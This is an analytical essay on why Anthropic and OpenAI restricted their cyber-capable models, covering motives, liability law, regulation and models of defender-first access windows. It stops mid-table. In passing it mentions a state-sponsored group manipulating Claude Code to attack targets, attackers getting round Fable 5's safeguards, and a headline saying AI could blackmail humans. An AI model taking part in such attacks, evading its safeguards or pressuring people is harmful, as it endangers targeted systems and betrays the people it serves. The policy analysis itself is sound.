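Anthropic had reason to want better relations with the US government. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, reports that the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain security risk earlier in 2026 and that a federal court later put the label on hold. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it said it was discussing the model with US officials, offered to help them assess the risks, and argued that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. It might have done this to repair its reputation in Washington or because it sincerely feared attacks on power grids and hospitals.

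If good standing with the government was the main aim, Anthropic should have been reluctant to widen access without the government's support. Anthropic had worked with the government on the June expansion of Project Glasswing, but three days after it released Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreign users. Either Anthropic misjudged how the government would react or it had stronger reasons to release the model. OpenAI's narrow preview of Sol, which the White House had requested, fits the good-standing explanation much better than its later decision to restrict GPT-5.6-Cyber does.

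Sales to large customers are another possible motive. Many of Project Glasswing's partners were large companies, and free credits could encourage them to keep using the model once they had to pay for it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were partners and also offered access to the model through their cloud services. OpenAI's announcements also look partly like sales material. Much of its May post was praise from executives at companies such as Cisco, Intel and Snyk.

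A company using restricted access to attract large customers would choose them for their spending and charge extra for the restricted version. Anthropic's choice of partners doesn't show whether it did this, because the companies that maintain the most important software often have the most money to spend. But Anthropic also gave access to open-source maintainers, who are poor sales prospects, and by November it charged no more for Mythos 5.2 than for the public version. It could still profit indirectly from the enterprise subscriptions that businesses needed for Claude Security.

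### Why the motives are hard to separate

A company can believe its model is dangerous, lack the chips to serve everyone, worry about lawsuits and welcome the publicity at the same time. People inside the company may also support the same restriction for different reasons. Much of what outsiders can observe fits more than one explanation.

| Observation | Explanations it fits |
|---|---|
| High price of Mythos Preview in April | High running costs; sales to large customers |
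| Access for a few dozen organisations first | Time for defenders; scarce computing power; sales to large customers |
| General release of Fable 5 in June | Better filters; lower running costs; competition |
| Blocks on distillation | Protection against copying; preventing copies without safeguards |
| Discussions with US officials | Concern about national security; good standing with the government |

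The most useful evidence comes from choices where concern about misuse and commercial motives would lead a company to act differently. Anthropic sells the same model at the same price with and without its cybersecurity blocks, and checks only the buyers of the less restricted version. OpenAI similarly sells Sol to everyone but restricts access to a version that refuses less. Concern about misuse explains these choices better than any of the commercial motives does. The evidence is weaker for the first two months of Mythos Preview, when Anthropic withheld all of the model's capabilities from the public. Anthropic's internal forecasts of computing capacity from that spring would help show whether it could have served the public at all.

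## Whether fear of liability explains the decisions

A company may also withhold a dangerous model because it fears having to pay for the damage. For this to explain what Anthropic and OpenAI did, four things have to be true:

1. A generally available model could help somebody cause a catastrophe.
2. Courts could make the developer compensate the victims.
3. The developer expects that they might.
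4. This expectation changes which models it releases, and to whom.

Anthropic has told investors that its models could contribute to a catastrophe and that people may sue it over harm the models cause. It is uncertain whether courts would make a developer pay. The liability explanation is weakest in connecting this risk to the decisions themselves, because no public statement has come to light in which either company names lawsuits as a reason for restricting Claude Mythos or GPT-5.6-Cyber.

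### What the companies have told investors

Anthropic's S-1, published on 26 October 2026, is the best evidence of what the company expects. An American company must file this document before it first sells shares to the public. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks to the business, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). These risks include the use of Anthropic's models for malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure, and the company adds that misuse in biology could do even greater harm. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that the company also cites a case from September 2025, when a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 targets. Only a few attempts succeeded. The case shows that serious attackers will use such models, but the damage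 was far from catastrophic.

Anthropic also warns investors that it could be sued over harm its models cause and may be unable to insure itself adequately, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that the company expects possible claims from misuse by third parties, the models' own behaviour and their use in high-risk settings. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that customers might sue even over an AI agent they had configured and supervised themselves, and that the possible harms include bodily injury and the release of hazardous substances. The company writes in its summary of risks, quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, that "our contractual protections and insurance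 may be insufficient".

Anthropic therefore knows that it could face very large claims, but this does not show that it withheld Mythos Preview for that reason. Companies list many risks in a prospectus partly because investors can sue them over any they omit, and Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common. Anthropic also published its prospectus more than six months after it restricted the model.

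Two passages bear more directly on the decision to withhold a model. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic says that it regularly judges whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it may fail to identify capabilities it should restrict. It also presents its trusted access programmes as a way to block misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. An investor could infer that less misuse means fewer lawsuits, but a company that cared only about the victims could have written the same sentences.

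Anthropic also describes a strong reason to release models quickly in the filing. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company attributes its revenue to new models and calls a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier. Any delay therefore costs the company money immediately, whereas a lawsuit over a catastrophe may never come.

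Less evidence is available for OpenAI, which submitted its own share-offering documents confidentially, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports. But the company had thought about lawsuits before 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which relays reporting by the Financial Times, says that OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims. Anthropic was already using its own funds towards a $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors, but a company can worry about such cases without expecting to pay for a cyberattack.

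### Whether a court would make the developer pay

Suppose criminals use a public model to attack a hospital and patients die. The patients' families have no contract with the developer, so they would have to rely on tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than broken contracts.

Their first option would be to sue for negligence. They would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it did not take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the deaths. In a well-known 1947 American judgment, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. By that test, a developer is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Gated access is such a precaution, and its main cost is lost sales.

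In negligence cases, courts in many American states refuse compensation for financial losses when the claimant has suffered no injury or property damage. If an attack shuts down a payment network, thousands of shops may lose a day's sales and have no claim. Such losses could make up a large part of the cost of a major cyberattack.

The families could also claim that the model was a defective product. Product liability does not always depend on carelessness. American courts recognise defects in manufacture, design and warnings. To prove a design defect in many states, the victim must show that the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer design. Anthropic and OpenAI have made this easier to show, because each sells restricted and permissive versions of closely related models. If a criminal obtained Claude Mythos 5 and used it in an attack, a victim could point to Claude Fable 5 as the safer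 design. Anthropic could reply that Fable 5 would not work for security teams, who need the abilities that its safeguards block.

American courts have not resolved whether an AI model is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a teenage user. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

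#### When a criminal does the damage

A developer's best defence may be that somebody else committed the crime. Courts often treat a deliberate crime as a superseding cause, an event that breaks the legal link between an earlier mistake and the harm. Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued the maker of the fertilizer used in the bomb, arguing that it could have made the fertilizer harder to detonate. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1998 because it did not consider the bombing a foreseeable result of selling fertilizer.

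The defence is weaker when the crime is the danger the defendant should have guarded against. In 2003 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss claims against airlines, airport security companies and Boeing over the attacks of 11 September 2001. Airport screening exists to keep hijackers off aircraft, so the airlines could not escape the claims simply by blaming the hijackers.

A frontier model resembles both cases in some ways. Like fertilizer, it is a general product that people overwhelmingly use for harmless purposes. But its developer tests whether it can help with attacks and trains it to refuse requests for that help, so the developer would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen an attack.

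Vetting customers can also affect a developer's liability. Under a doctrine called negligent entrustment, a supplier can be liable for giving a dangerous item to someone it knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it. The standard example is lending a car to a drunk driver. OpenAI's identity checks and Anthropic's selection of partners would help each company show that it took care in choosing who received its permissive models. But a company that collects information about its customers would also find it harder to defend overlooking a warning sign.

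#### How published warnings could help or hurt

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published warnings about what their models can do. A warning can help a company in court if the company used it to tell users about a danger they could avoid, or followed it with sensible precautions. It does little against a claim by third parties such as the hospital's patients, who never read the system card and could not have protected themselves if they had.

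The same documents could also help the victims. They show that the developer foresaw the attack, which weakens the argument that the crime broke the chain of causation. They may also support punitive damages, which American courts can add to compensation to punish malicious or reckless conduct. A company is most exposed if it publicly calls a model too dangerous for general release, releases it anyway without much better safeguards, and then learns of an attack. A company worried mainly about lawsuits might therefore restrict its model quietly. Anthropic publicly announced the danger of Mythos Preview and described embarrassing incidents from its own tests, which is some evidence that fear of liability did not dominate its decision.

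American federal courts do not let a victim use safety improvements made after an accident as proof of negligence, because doing so could discourage companies from making them. The rule does not protect restrictions that a developer adopted before an attack.

### Duties to report and duties to compensate

Most of the new laws on frontier AI would not compensate victims. They require developers to assess risks and publish or report information, and they let public authorities impose fines. Perez notes that American state laws on AI require reporting, assessment or disclosure but do not let officials stop a system.

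| Law | State of the law in late 2026 | What the developer must do | Who can enforce it | What a victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | State attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | Nothing under this law |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | State attorney general; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Nothing under this law |
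| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks | European Commission; up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover | Nothing under these rules |
| EU Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) | Applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Compensate people harmed by a defective product | The injured person, in a national court | Compensation for death, injury, and damage to private property or data |

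The law firm CMS points out in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that SB 53 does not prohibit the release of a model with catastrophic risks, and it considers a fine of $1 million "hardly a major disincentive". The European rules have more force. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice must complete a full risk assessment two weeks before they put a model on the European market, and may release it there only if they find the risk acceptable. A fine of 3% of Anthropic's revenue would be about $1 billion, since thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts that revenue at about $35 billion over the year to September 2026. But CMS doubts whether these rules applied to Mythos Preview while the public could not use it, so in April the rules may have given Anthropic a reason to keep the model off the European market.

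Reporting duties can still affect lawsuits indirectly. A victim's lawyer can compare what the developer did with the precautions it described in its published framework, and an incident report may show that the developer already knew of a problem.

#### The new European rules on defective products

The EU Product Liability Directive gives victims a right to compensation. It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. If the technical details make this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link when the victim shows that it is likely. Courts can also order a developer to disclose relevant evidence.

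The directive weakens the defence that a criminal was to blame. A manufacturer's liability does not fall because a third party's act contributed to the damage, provided a defect in the product also caused it. The victim would still have to show that helping an attacker made the model defective. That may be difficult, since people are not entitled to expect a product to be impossible to misuse.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses. A patient injured during an attack on a hospital could sue, but the hospital could not use the directive to recover its costs. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive that would have made negligence claims involving AI easier.

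The new directive is a poor explanation for the original restrictions because it applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 and OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber in August, so neither restriction avoided liability under the directive. Lawyers may well have considered the directive in later decisions. If fear of liability matters a great deal, European customers should get more restricted versions of models than American customers after 9 December.

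### The Illinois bill to limit liability

The developers' positions on an Illinois bill are better evidence than anything in a prospectus. State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced Senate Bill 3444 on 4 February 2026, PPC Land reports. It would protect frontier developers from certain lawsuits over "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or more than $1 billion in property damage. According to Fortune (2026), the protection would extend to cases in which AI helped someone create or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would apply only if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*).

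OpenAI supported the bill. Anthropic opposed it, and its representative Cesar Fernandez called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Hoodline (2026) reports that Anthropic favoured a rival plan with enforceable safety rules, incident reporting and outside audits. Audits may prevent harm, but they do not compensate people who are harmed. In May the Illinois legislature was still considering both plans.

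OpenAI's support for the bill suggests that it takes catastrophic liability seriously, since it would otherwise have little reason to put political effort into a liability shield. But the shield is also an alternative to withholding, because it would let OpenAI sell a dangerous model more widely at less legal risk, provided that the company published its reports and was not reckless. Anthropic's opposition is evidence against the idea that fear of lawsuits drives its decisions, but it is not conclusive. Anthropic may have expected the bill to fail, or thought that liability would hurt less careful rivals more, and supporting the bill would have damaged its reputation for caution.

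### Why liability may deter too little

Even if courts would order a developer to pay, it cannot pay more than it has. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm is judgment-proof when it could cause more damage than its assets can cover.

In Shavell's argument, a firm spends *x* on precautions, *p(x)* is the chance of an accident after that spending, *L* is the loss to the victims, and *A* is the firm's assets. Society is best off when *x* + *p(x)L* is as small as possible. But if the firm is liable for every accident and *A* is smaller than *L*, its own expected cost is only *x* + *p(x)A*, so it spends too little on precautions. It may also go ahead with an activity that society would be better off without.

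The problem is less severe under a negligence rule, because a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing and so has an additional reason to be careful. But if its assets are small enough compared with the possible harm, precautions may still cost more than the firm's expected loss from being held liable, even if liability would take everything it has.

Commey represents this gap with one number in his model of release decisions, the share of the expected harm that a private laboratory counts as its own. The laboratory maximises its profit minus that share of the harm, whereas society should count all of it. Limited assets are one reason the share may be small.

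#### Insurance

Insurance could in principle add to the money available for victims, but very little exists for catastrophes on this scale. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. OpenAI's reported cover of $300 million would pay 0.03% of a $1 trillion loss.

Insurers are also excluding AI from ordinary policies. According to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in commercial general liability policies across 49 American states by mid-2026. Some specialised AI policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose. Others exclude systems that the customer cannot explain, which could be a very broad exclusion for a large language model. National Law Review compares this to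 cyber insurance, where insurers first added exclusions to general policies and later developed dedicated cyber policies. Cover for less extreme AI losses may therefore become easier to find.

The lack of insurance has mixed effects on a developer's caution. An uninsured company pays every claim from its own money until the money runs out, which gives it more reason to avoid moderate losses. But it has no insurer to inspect its safeguards and charge more if they are poor. Shavell found that compulsory insurance can improve incentives if the insurer can observe how careful the firm is, but can worsen them otherwise.

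#### Harm that no court can trace

Some victims could never prove that a particular model helped their attacker. The attacker may have used several models, deleted the records, or worked from a country that does not cooperate with foreign police. The developer may hold the only surviving record of the requests but may not know what the user did with the answers.

Under gated access, a model has fewer users and the developer knows who they are, so investigators can trace an attack more easily. General release leads to more misuse, but each case may be harder to connect to the developer. A company that cared only about lawsuits would have to weigh the lower risk of harm under gated access against the greater chance that a court could link any harm to its model.

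Developers may also expect the government to limit what they owe after a disaster. Within two weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks, Congress passed a law that limited the airlines' liability to their insurance cover. If developers expect similar treatment, the threat of bankruptcy gives them less reason to be careful.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how strongly the result depends on a developer's assets. Suppose a company has finished a model with dangerous abilities. General release would earn $2.0 billion and carry a 2% chance of an attack that causes $1,000 billion of damage. Gated access would earn $0.3 billion and carry a 0.2% chance of the same attack. The company is certain to be held liable, has no insurance, and chooses the option with the higher expected return.

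| In billions of dollars | General release | Gated access |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before claims | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Expected damage to the victims | 20.0 | 2.0 |
| Expected payment with 100 at stake | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Expected return with 100 at stake | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Expected payment with 50 at stake | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Expected return with 50 at stake | 1.0 | 0.2 |

If the company has $100 billion at stake, general release adds $1.8 billion of expected payments and $1.7 billion of profit, so withholding leaves it $0.1 billion better off. If the company has $50 billion at stake, general release adds the same profit but only $0.9 billion of expected payments, so releasing leaves it $0.8 billion better off. The two options are equal when the company has about $94 billion at stake.

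The victims' expected losses are the same in both cases. General release adds $18 billion of expected damage for $1.7 billion of extra profit. The poorer company releases the model because most of that damage would fall on other people. General release would also benefit customers, but those benefits would have to be very large to justify it.

The richer company's decision to withhold would reverse if victims' chance of winning in court fell only from certainty to 90%, because the added payments would drop to about $1.6 billion and general release would again be the better choice. The decision also depends on the legal rule. If a court accepted gated access as reasonable care, the company would owe nothing after an attack under that option, and withholding would be the better choice whenever the company had more than $85 billion at stake.

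Anthropic and OpenAI both have assets in the range where such differences matter. According to thezvi, Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* reports that OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, and that Anthropic has since raised $81 billion by selling shares. With $131.7 billion at stake, the total Anthropic held in June, the company in the example would withhold the model if victims had at least a 72% chance of winning.

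Victims might not receive all of that money. Anthropic has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel, and in a bankruptcy these suppliers could compete with victims for whatever was left. But a ruinous judgment could also wipe out the value of the owners' shares, and investors recently valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion. Much of that value might vanish after a catastrophe even if nobody sued, because customers would leave and governments would impose new rules. A company that withholds a model to avoid those other losses is protecting its business for reasons other than fear of liability.

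The example shows that fear of liability could make a rich developer withhold a model but fail to restrain a developer with half as much to lose. The calculation is invented and the actual probabilities are unknown, so nobody can infer a company's motive from it.

### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed a way for liability to deter harms that would cost more than a firm's assets could cover. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should award punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. The developer would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happened, while it still had the money. Weil also supports compulsory insurance and, for the most dangerous AI activities, strict liability, which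 would remove the need to prove carelessness.

In the example, with $100 billion at stake, general release creates $20 billion of expected damage, of which the company expects to pay $2 billion. If release also creates a 20% chance of a smaller attack that does $1 billion of damage and reveals the same danger, a punitive award of $90 billion after the smaller attack would add the missing $18 billion to what the company expects to pay, since 20% of $90 billion is $18 billion.

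The proposal is hard to put into practice. That award is 90 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution. Courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, whereas Weil would allow them without either. Legislatures could change the requirement of malice or recklessness more easily than the constitutional limit.

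The proposal also works only if smaller accidents are fairly common. If the smaller attack had only a 10% chance, the award would have to be $180 billion, more than the company has at stake. Some catastrophes may happen without any smaller accident that reveals the danger. Juries would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, which the developer's own experts may be unable to do. Companies would have a strong reason to conceal near misses.

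Very large awards could also make developers too cautious. A developer receives only part of the benefit when a hospital uses its model to find and repair a flaw, but under Weil's rule it would pay for nearly all the expected damage. It might keep a model from defenders even when wider access would do more good than harm. Weil's supporters can answer that developers currently have the opposite incentive, and that the harm developers ignore may be far larger than the benefits they cannot charge for.

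### Evidence that would separate the two motives

Changes in the law offer the clearest way to tell whether developers withhold models from fear of liability or from concern for victims. Suppose Illinois or another large jurisdiction protected developers from lawsuits, and a company then widened access without improving its safeguards. Fear of liability would then seem to have been an important reason for the restriction, because a company concerned about the harm itself would keep the restriction. If a company tightened restrictions only in Europe after 9 December 2026, that would also point to liability, unless another European rule explained the change.

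Outsiders could also check whether a developer spends extra to reduce harm that it could not be made to pay for, such as business losses that courts do not compensate, attacks that investigators could not trace to the model, and damage far beyond the company's assets. Such spending would suggest concern for the victims, although a company might also do it to protect its reputation.

The terms on liability and access in Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements with partners could be more informative about their motives than their public announcements. A developer worried mainly about lawsuits should be willing to relax its restrictions for a customer or government that agreed to pay any claims, while one worried about attacks would still ask who would use the model and how.

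The most direct evidence would be internal records from before the April and August decisions that show whether the decision-makers discussed expected legal claims or expected attacks. A lawsuit could force the companies to disclose some of these records, but they could probably withhold their lawyers' advice as privileged, and any discussion of liability would most likely appear in that advice.

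## When a head start for defenders reduces harm

Withholding a model from attackers only postpones attacks unless defenders use the time to repair their software. Anthropic promised the members of Project Glasswing "a head start". The case for giving them one is that patching takes more steps than attacking. If both sides receive a better model on the same day, both work faster and the attacker still tends to finish first. Defenders who receive it earlier may finish before the attacker does.

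### The precedent in vulnerability disclosure

Coordinated disclosure already gives software makers a head start on individual flaws. Landolt and colleagues list two conditions for it to work besides slow rediscovery. Attackers must not already know about the flaw, and they must need longer to work it out from the patch than users need to install the patch. In 2008, the economist Ashish Arora and two co-authors showed that under such conditions it is best to give the maker a limited period before the flaw is made public. The maker needs time to write a patch, but it has little reason to hurry without a deadline.

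It used to be rare for two parties to find the same software flaw independently. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that other people find about 5.7% of privately held zero-day vulnerabilities each year, which implies a chance of about 1.4% that somebody else finds a given flaw during a 90-day embargo. In October 2026, however, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug they find with a language model as already public.

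A defender-first window applies the same idea to the model that finds the flaws. Commey points out that the two have the same structure.

| | Coordinated disclosure | Defender-first window |
|---|---|---|
| What the holder keeps back | Details of one flaw | A model that can find many flaws |
| Who has it early | The software's maker | Selected defenders |
| What they must finish in time | One patch | Patches for the serious flaws they find |
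| What can end the advantage early | Somebody else finds the flaw | Attackers obtain a comparable model |
| Usual length | 90 days | No convention yet |

### A race between patch and exploit

In their analysis, published in July 2026, Landolt and colleagues model a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer moves first by choosing the length of a window, in seven-day rounds, during which the defender can use the new model and the attacker has to use the previous generation. If the window is zero, both get the new model at once. The developer can also choose an embargo, which keeps the new model from both for all 48 rounds of the game.

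The defender and the attacker then race to patch or exploit up to three flaws. In each round, each player can attempt one step on one flaw, and the chance of success depends on which AI model the player has. The defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker must find a flaw and build an exploit, and can then attack in every later round. Once the defender has shipped a patch, the attacker can also build an exploit by comparing the old and new versions of the software.

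Attacks can still do damage after a patch ships because users install it gradually, over nine rounds. Landolt and colleagues based this figure on the roughly 63 days that software companies take on average to fix a known flaw. (The match with Anthropic's 63-day window before the release of Fable 5 is a coincidence.) Each round of attack does one unit of damage multiplied by the share of machines still unpatched.

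Landolt and colleagues solve the game by working backwards from the last round, calculating each player's best strategy against an opponent who also plays as well as possible. This gives the expected damage for each possible window. The developer chooses the window with the lowest total of expected damage, the defender's costs, and a penalty of 0.05 units for every round in which it keeps the model from the attacker.

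The success rates that Landolt and colleagues use for Claude Mythos Preview show why the order of access matters. In each one-week round, a player with that model has a 31% chance of finding a flaw, and an attacker who has found one has a 26% chance of turning it into an exploit. The exploit step therefore takes 1/0.26 rounds on average, or almost four weeks. Adding the average times for each step gives the average time for a single flaw, leaving aside the players' tactics and the attacker's option of copying from a patch.

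| Who has which model | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

If both sides get the better model at the same time, the attacker's lead doubles from about a week and a half to three weeks. Giving it to the defender first puts the defender a week and a half ahead instead. The attacker gains more from equal access partly because the defender has more steps to complete, and partly because Mythos Preview improved most at building exploits. The attacker's success rate at building exploits rises from 14% to 26%, while the defender's success rate at testing patches rises only from 29% to 37%.

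### A window of 168 days for Mythos Preview

With two flaws, the developer's best choice for Mythos Preview is a window of 24 rounds, or 168 days. Compared with immediate release to everyone, this window lowers the attack frequency by about a fifth, from 0.34 to 0.27. It also reduces the defender's loss by about 3.5 units, which is as much damage as an attacker could do in 3.5 rounds against a completely unpatched system.

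Landolt and colleagues also calculated what happens when both sides always have the same model. As the model improves from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, to Mythos Preview, the attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34, but the defender's losses barely change. The 168-day window therefore brings attacks back to about the level when both sides have GPT-4o.

An embargo leaves both sides with the older model, so it does not help the defender in this way. This is an argument for gated access over keeping a model entirely inside the company. Anthropic's decision in April to give access to about 50 organisations but not the public resembles the policy that performs best in the game.

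The exact figure of 168 days is much less reliable. With one flaw instead of two, the best window falls to 12 rounds, or 84 days. The calculation becomes too large to solve with more than a few flaws, whereas Mythos Preview found thousands. The result also depends on the penalty for delay, which Landolt and colleagues had no public data to set. They present the window as evidence for an early-access strategy, not as a precise duration.

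The success rates are another weakness, because nobody has measured how often an attacker with Mythos Preview completes each step in a week. Landolt and colleagues instead had GPT-5.1 play five security experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, who each estimated the rates from benchmark results and system cards. To test how much the answer depended on these estimates, Landolt and colleagues solved the one-flaw game 150 times with rates drawn from their range. A defender-first window of some length was best in 95% of the draws for Mythos Preview. But GPT-5.1 played all five experts, so they could share a mistake that drawing from the range of their estimates would not reveal.

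The game also assumes that a single defender protects all software and receives the new model. In practice, most maintainers and security teams were outside Project Glasswing. A patch by Google or Microsoft protects many other organisations, but it doesn't protect a program whose maintainer never had access to the model.

The most doubtful assumption is that attackers get access only when the developer releases the model. In the game, they cannot steal the new model or use a rival's equivalent, and no rival developer can release first. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between developers to future work. If a comparable model becomes available after three months, defenders lose the predicted protection for the last two and a half months of a 168-day window.

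### Who has to wait

Commey argues that withholding a model delays only people who have no other route to a comparable capability. An intelligence agency or a well-funded criminal group might steal the weights, distil the hosted model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains an open-source program may be unable to do any of these things legally or affordably. Withholding could then delay defenders more than the attackers it is meant to stop.

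The July attack on Hugging Face partly illustrates this. When the company's security team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers, safeguards on commercial models blocked the requests because the material contained real attack commands. This delayed the team, which finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. A team without the hardware or skill to run such a model would have waited longer. Commey cautions that the case does not show how often this happens.

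Commey compares the yearly rates at which attackers (λ_S) and excluded defenders (λ_D) acquire substitutes. At a rate of 0.95, the average wait is 1/0.95 years, or a little over a year. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add up. He assumes that the chance of success stays constant over time, which simplifies the mathematics but leaves out sudden events, such as the release of a strong open-weight model that everyone can download on the same day.

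Commey then calculates how much time each group can expect to spend with the capability under restriction, giving less weight to later years. With a yearly discount rate of ρ, a group with rate λ can expect λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)) discounted years. This increases with λ, so attackers get more time with the capability than excluded defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. With his illustrative rates of 0.95 for attackers, 0.70 for defenders and 0.35 for discounting, attackers get about 2.09 discounted years and defenders about 1.90.

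This does not mean the developer should release the model. Commey distinguishes sophisticated attackers from opportunistic ones, who will use a dangerous tool if it is easy to get but will not go to much trouble to find a substitute. After one year of restriction at the same rates, a sophisticated attacker has a 61% chance of having a substitute, so immediate release would have added 39 percentage points to the attacker's chance of having such a tool. It would have added 50 points for an excluded defender and nearly 100 for an opportunist with no other way to get one. Release most helps those with the fewest alternatives, including both casual criminals and volunteer maintainers.

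Withholding a model from broad release can also be the better policy when its capabilities help attackers much more than defenders, even if defenders are slower to find substitutes. In a simplified version of his analysis, Commey shows that the case for broad release always gets stronger as attackers find substitutes faster. Sometimes release becomes the better policy once they find them fast enough. But if casual misuse would be severe enough, the developer should keep control however quickly sophisticated attackers catch up.

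### How long the window has to last

Commey's analysis also gives a simple formula for whether a defender-first window works. A selected defender benefits from its exclusive access only if it gets its protection into use before two other events: attackers obtain a substitute, and the developer releases the model publicly. The probability of this is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ) × τ))

where

- μ is the rate per year at which selected defenders turn access into working protection,
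- λ is the rate per year at which sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute (λ_S above),
- τ is the length of the window in years, and
- exp is the exponential function, the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in the brackets.

The fraction at the front is the chance that the defender beats the attacker if the window never closes. The second part is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the window closes.

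With Commey's illustrative rates of 2.5 for μ and 0.95 for λ, the fraction is 2.5/3.45, or about 0.72. For a window of 63 days, τ is 0.173 and the second part is about 0.45, so the probability of a useful head start is about 0.33. For the 168 days that Landolt and colleagues calculated, it is about 0.58. The table also gives results for other rates. The last row uses rates from one of Commey's examples, with slow defenders and fast attackers.

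| Defenders' rate μ | Attackers' rate λ | 63 days | 168 days | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

In a short window, defenders mostly fail because they run out of time. At Commey's rates, there is a 55% chance that neither side has finished within 63 days, and only about a 12% chance that attackers have obtained a substitute first. Doubling the defenders' speed raises their chance of success from 33% to 54%, while tripling the attackers' speed lowers it only to 28%. The attackers' speed matters more in a long window, and it limits the defenders' chance of success however long the window lasts. In the last row, even an unlimited window gives defenders a useful head start only one time in nine.

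Commey chose the rates to illustrate his argument, so these probabilities don't estimate what happened with Mythos Preview. The formula also describes a single representative defender whose protection always works. His value for μ implies that half of defenders finish within about 101 days, which is at least plausible for part of the process. Lbath and colleagues examined flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a long-running disclosure programme, and found that makers took a median of 96 to 119 days from report to fix in every year since 2016. But that figure covers only flaws that makers fixed, and it leaves out the time needed to find the flaw and install the patch, so full protection probably takes longer.

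The figure for 63 days also understates the window for security work, which lasted beyond 9 June for as long as Fable 5's safeguards held. Counting from 7 April to late November would give a probability of a little under two-thirds at Commey's rates. An attacker who found a reliable way past the safeguards would count as having obtained a substitute, which would raise λ.

### Four policies compared across 2,048 settings

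A head start is only one effect of a release decision, so Commey combines it with others, including the general benefits of access, casual misuse and the downside of releasing a model that the developer cannot recall. He scores four policies under 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs and counts how often each policy scores best.

| Policy | Share of settings in which it is best |
|---|---|
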